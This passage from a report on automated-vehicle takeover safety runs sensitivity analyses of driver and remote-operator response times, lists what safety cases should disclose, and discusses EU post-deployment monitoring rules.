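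### When the claim fails

Without suitable field data, an analyst can do a *sensitivity sweep* by rerunning the calculation with a range of response times. The sweep should include slow but plausible medians and different amounts of variation between drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives the mean and standard deviation of takeover times in 28 experimental conditions. If the times in each condition were lognormal, their log standard deviations would range from about 0.26 to 0.56.

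The table repeats the 75 m braking example, in which drivers have 1.21 s to respond, for median response times from 0.7 to 2.5 s. The original example had a log standard deviation of 0.35. Suppose the manufacturer claims that at most 10% of drivers would hit the obstacle.

| Median response time | Crashes, log standard deviation 0.25 | Crashes, 0.35 | Crashes, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 1% | 6% | 16% |
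| 0.8 s | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 0.9 s | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| 1.0 s | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| 1.2 s | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 1.5 s | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| 2.0 s | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| 2.5 s | over 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Median above which the claim fails | 0.88 s | 0.78 s | 0.60 s |

With the original spread, the claim fails once the median response time exceeds 0.78 s. If 5% of drivers never respond, it fails above 0.69 s, so it would fail even for the forewarned drivers. Summala's figures for surprised drivers in urgent situations were 1.0 to 1.3 s, well above every limit in the bottom row, so the manufacturer can see that the claim is wrong without field data.

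By the same calculation, the obstacle would have to be visible from about 103 m for the claim to be true with a median response time of 1.5 s and the original spread.

At 120 m, the claim holds for median response times up to 1.9 s, assuming that everyone responds. That range includes Green's and Summala's figures for surprised drivers who were driving manually. But students in the Padua simulator took 3.5 s on average at the first failure, partly because they waited to see whether the automated car would brake. The claim at 120 m therefore depends on whether real owners would also wait, and the manufacturer would need field data or a surprise trial to find out.

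### What a safety report should disclose

A reader can't judge a response time without knowing how the researchers obtained it. The table lists what a report should include, using the road drivers in Eriksson and colleagues' study as an example.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| What operators were told | The system might ask them to take control, and they should do so only when it felt safe |
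| Earlier exposures | About 12 takeovers each in a 20-minute drive |
| When the clock started and stopped | From the request until the car's display showed that the mode had changed |
| Distribution of response times | Median 3.08 s, middle half spanning 1.16 s, from 1.21 to 15.41 s |
| Non-response rate | No figure given |
| Response time on which the safety claim depends | None, because the study made no safety claim |

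A careful reader who saw the entries for earlier exposures and non-responses would not use 3.08 s for a driver's first silent failure. Most of these takeovers came after several others within a few minutes.

A safety case should include the last entry in the claim itself. For the braking example, the manufacturer could write that at most 10% of drivers would crash if the median response time is no longer than 0.78 s, the log standard deviation is 0.35, and every driver responds. An approval authority could then ask for evidence of each of these three conditions, which a crash rate of 6% reported alone would leave out.

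European Union law already requires some of this for simulations of fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to identify the settings that most affect a simulation's results. If they can't determine the value of a critical setting, they must give a distribution or confidence interval, and they must add safety margins where the results are uncertain. These rules don't specifically address human response times, but if a simulation includes a remote operator whose delay strongly affects the outcome, the manufacturer should have to treat that delay the same way.

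### Monitoring after approval

The same regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, on a fixed route or while parking. Nobody inside or outside drives the vehicle while the system is on, but a remote operator may, for example, tell it to stop safely or restart the automation.

Manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of any safety-critical event, including collisions that injure someone, and have a month to report certain other problems they need to fix. They must also report to the approval authority every year and show that safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale. These duties come from the 2022 text, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended.

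A manufacturer's assumption about operators can be wrong for years and still be consistent with its annual reports. Suppose a manufacturer assumes that remote operators miss 1% of requests for help, when they actually miss 5%. In a year with 20 requests, there is a 36% chance that operators will miss none of them. The EU's 2022 list of reportable events includes requests for an operator to intervene after a system failure, but not how long the operator took to respond. Manufacturers should record that time for every request, including harmless ones, because slow operators would show up in response times long before they showed up in accident counts.

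It is probably too early to expect many revised assumptions from this kind of monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Elsewhere, people rethought their assumptions only after accidents or independent tests, as with MCAS and the TSA's covert-test pass rates.
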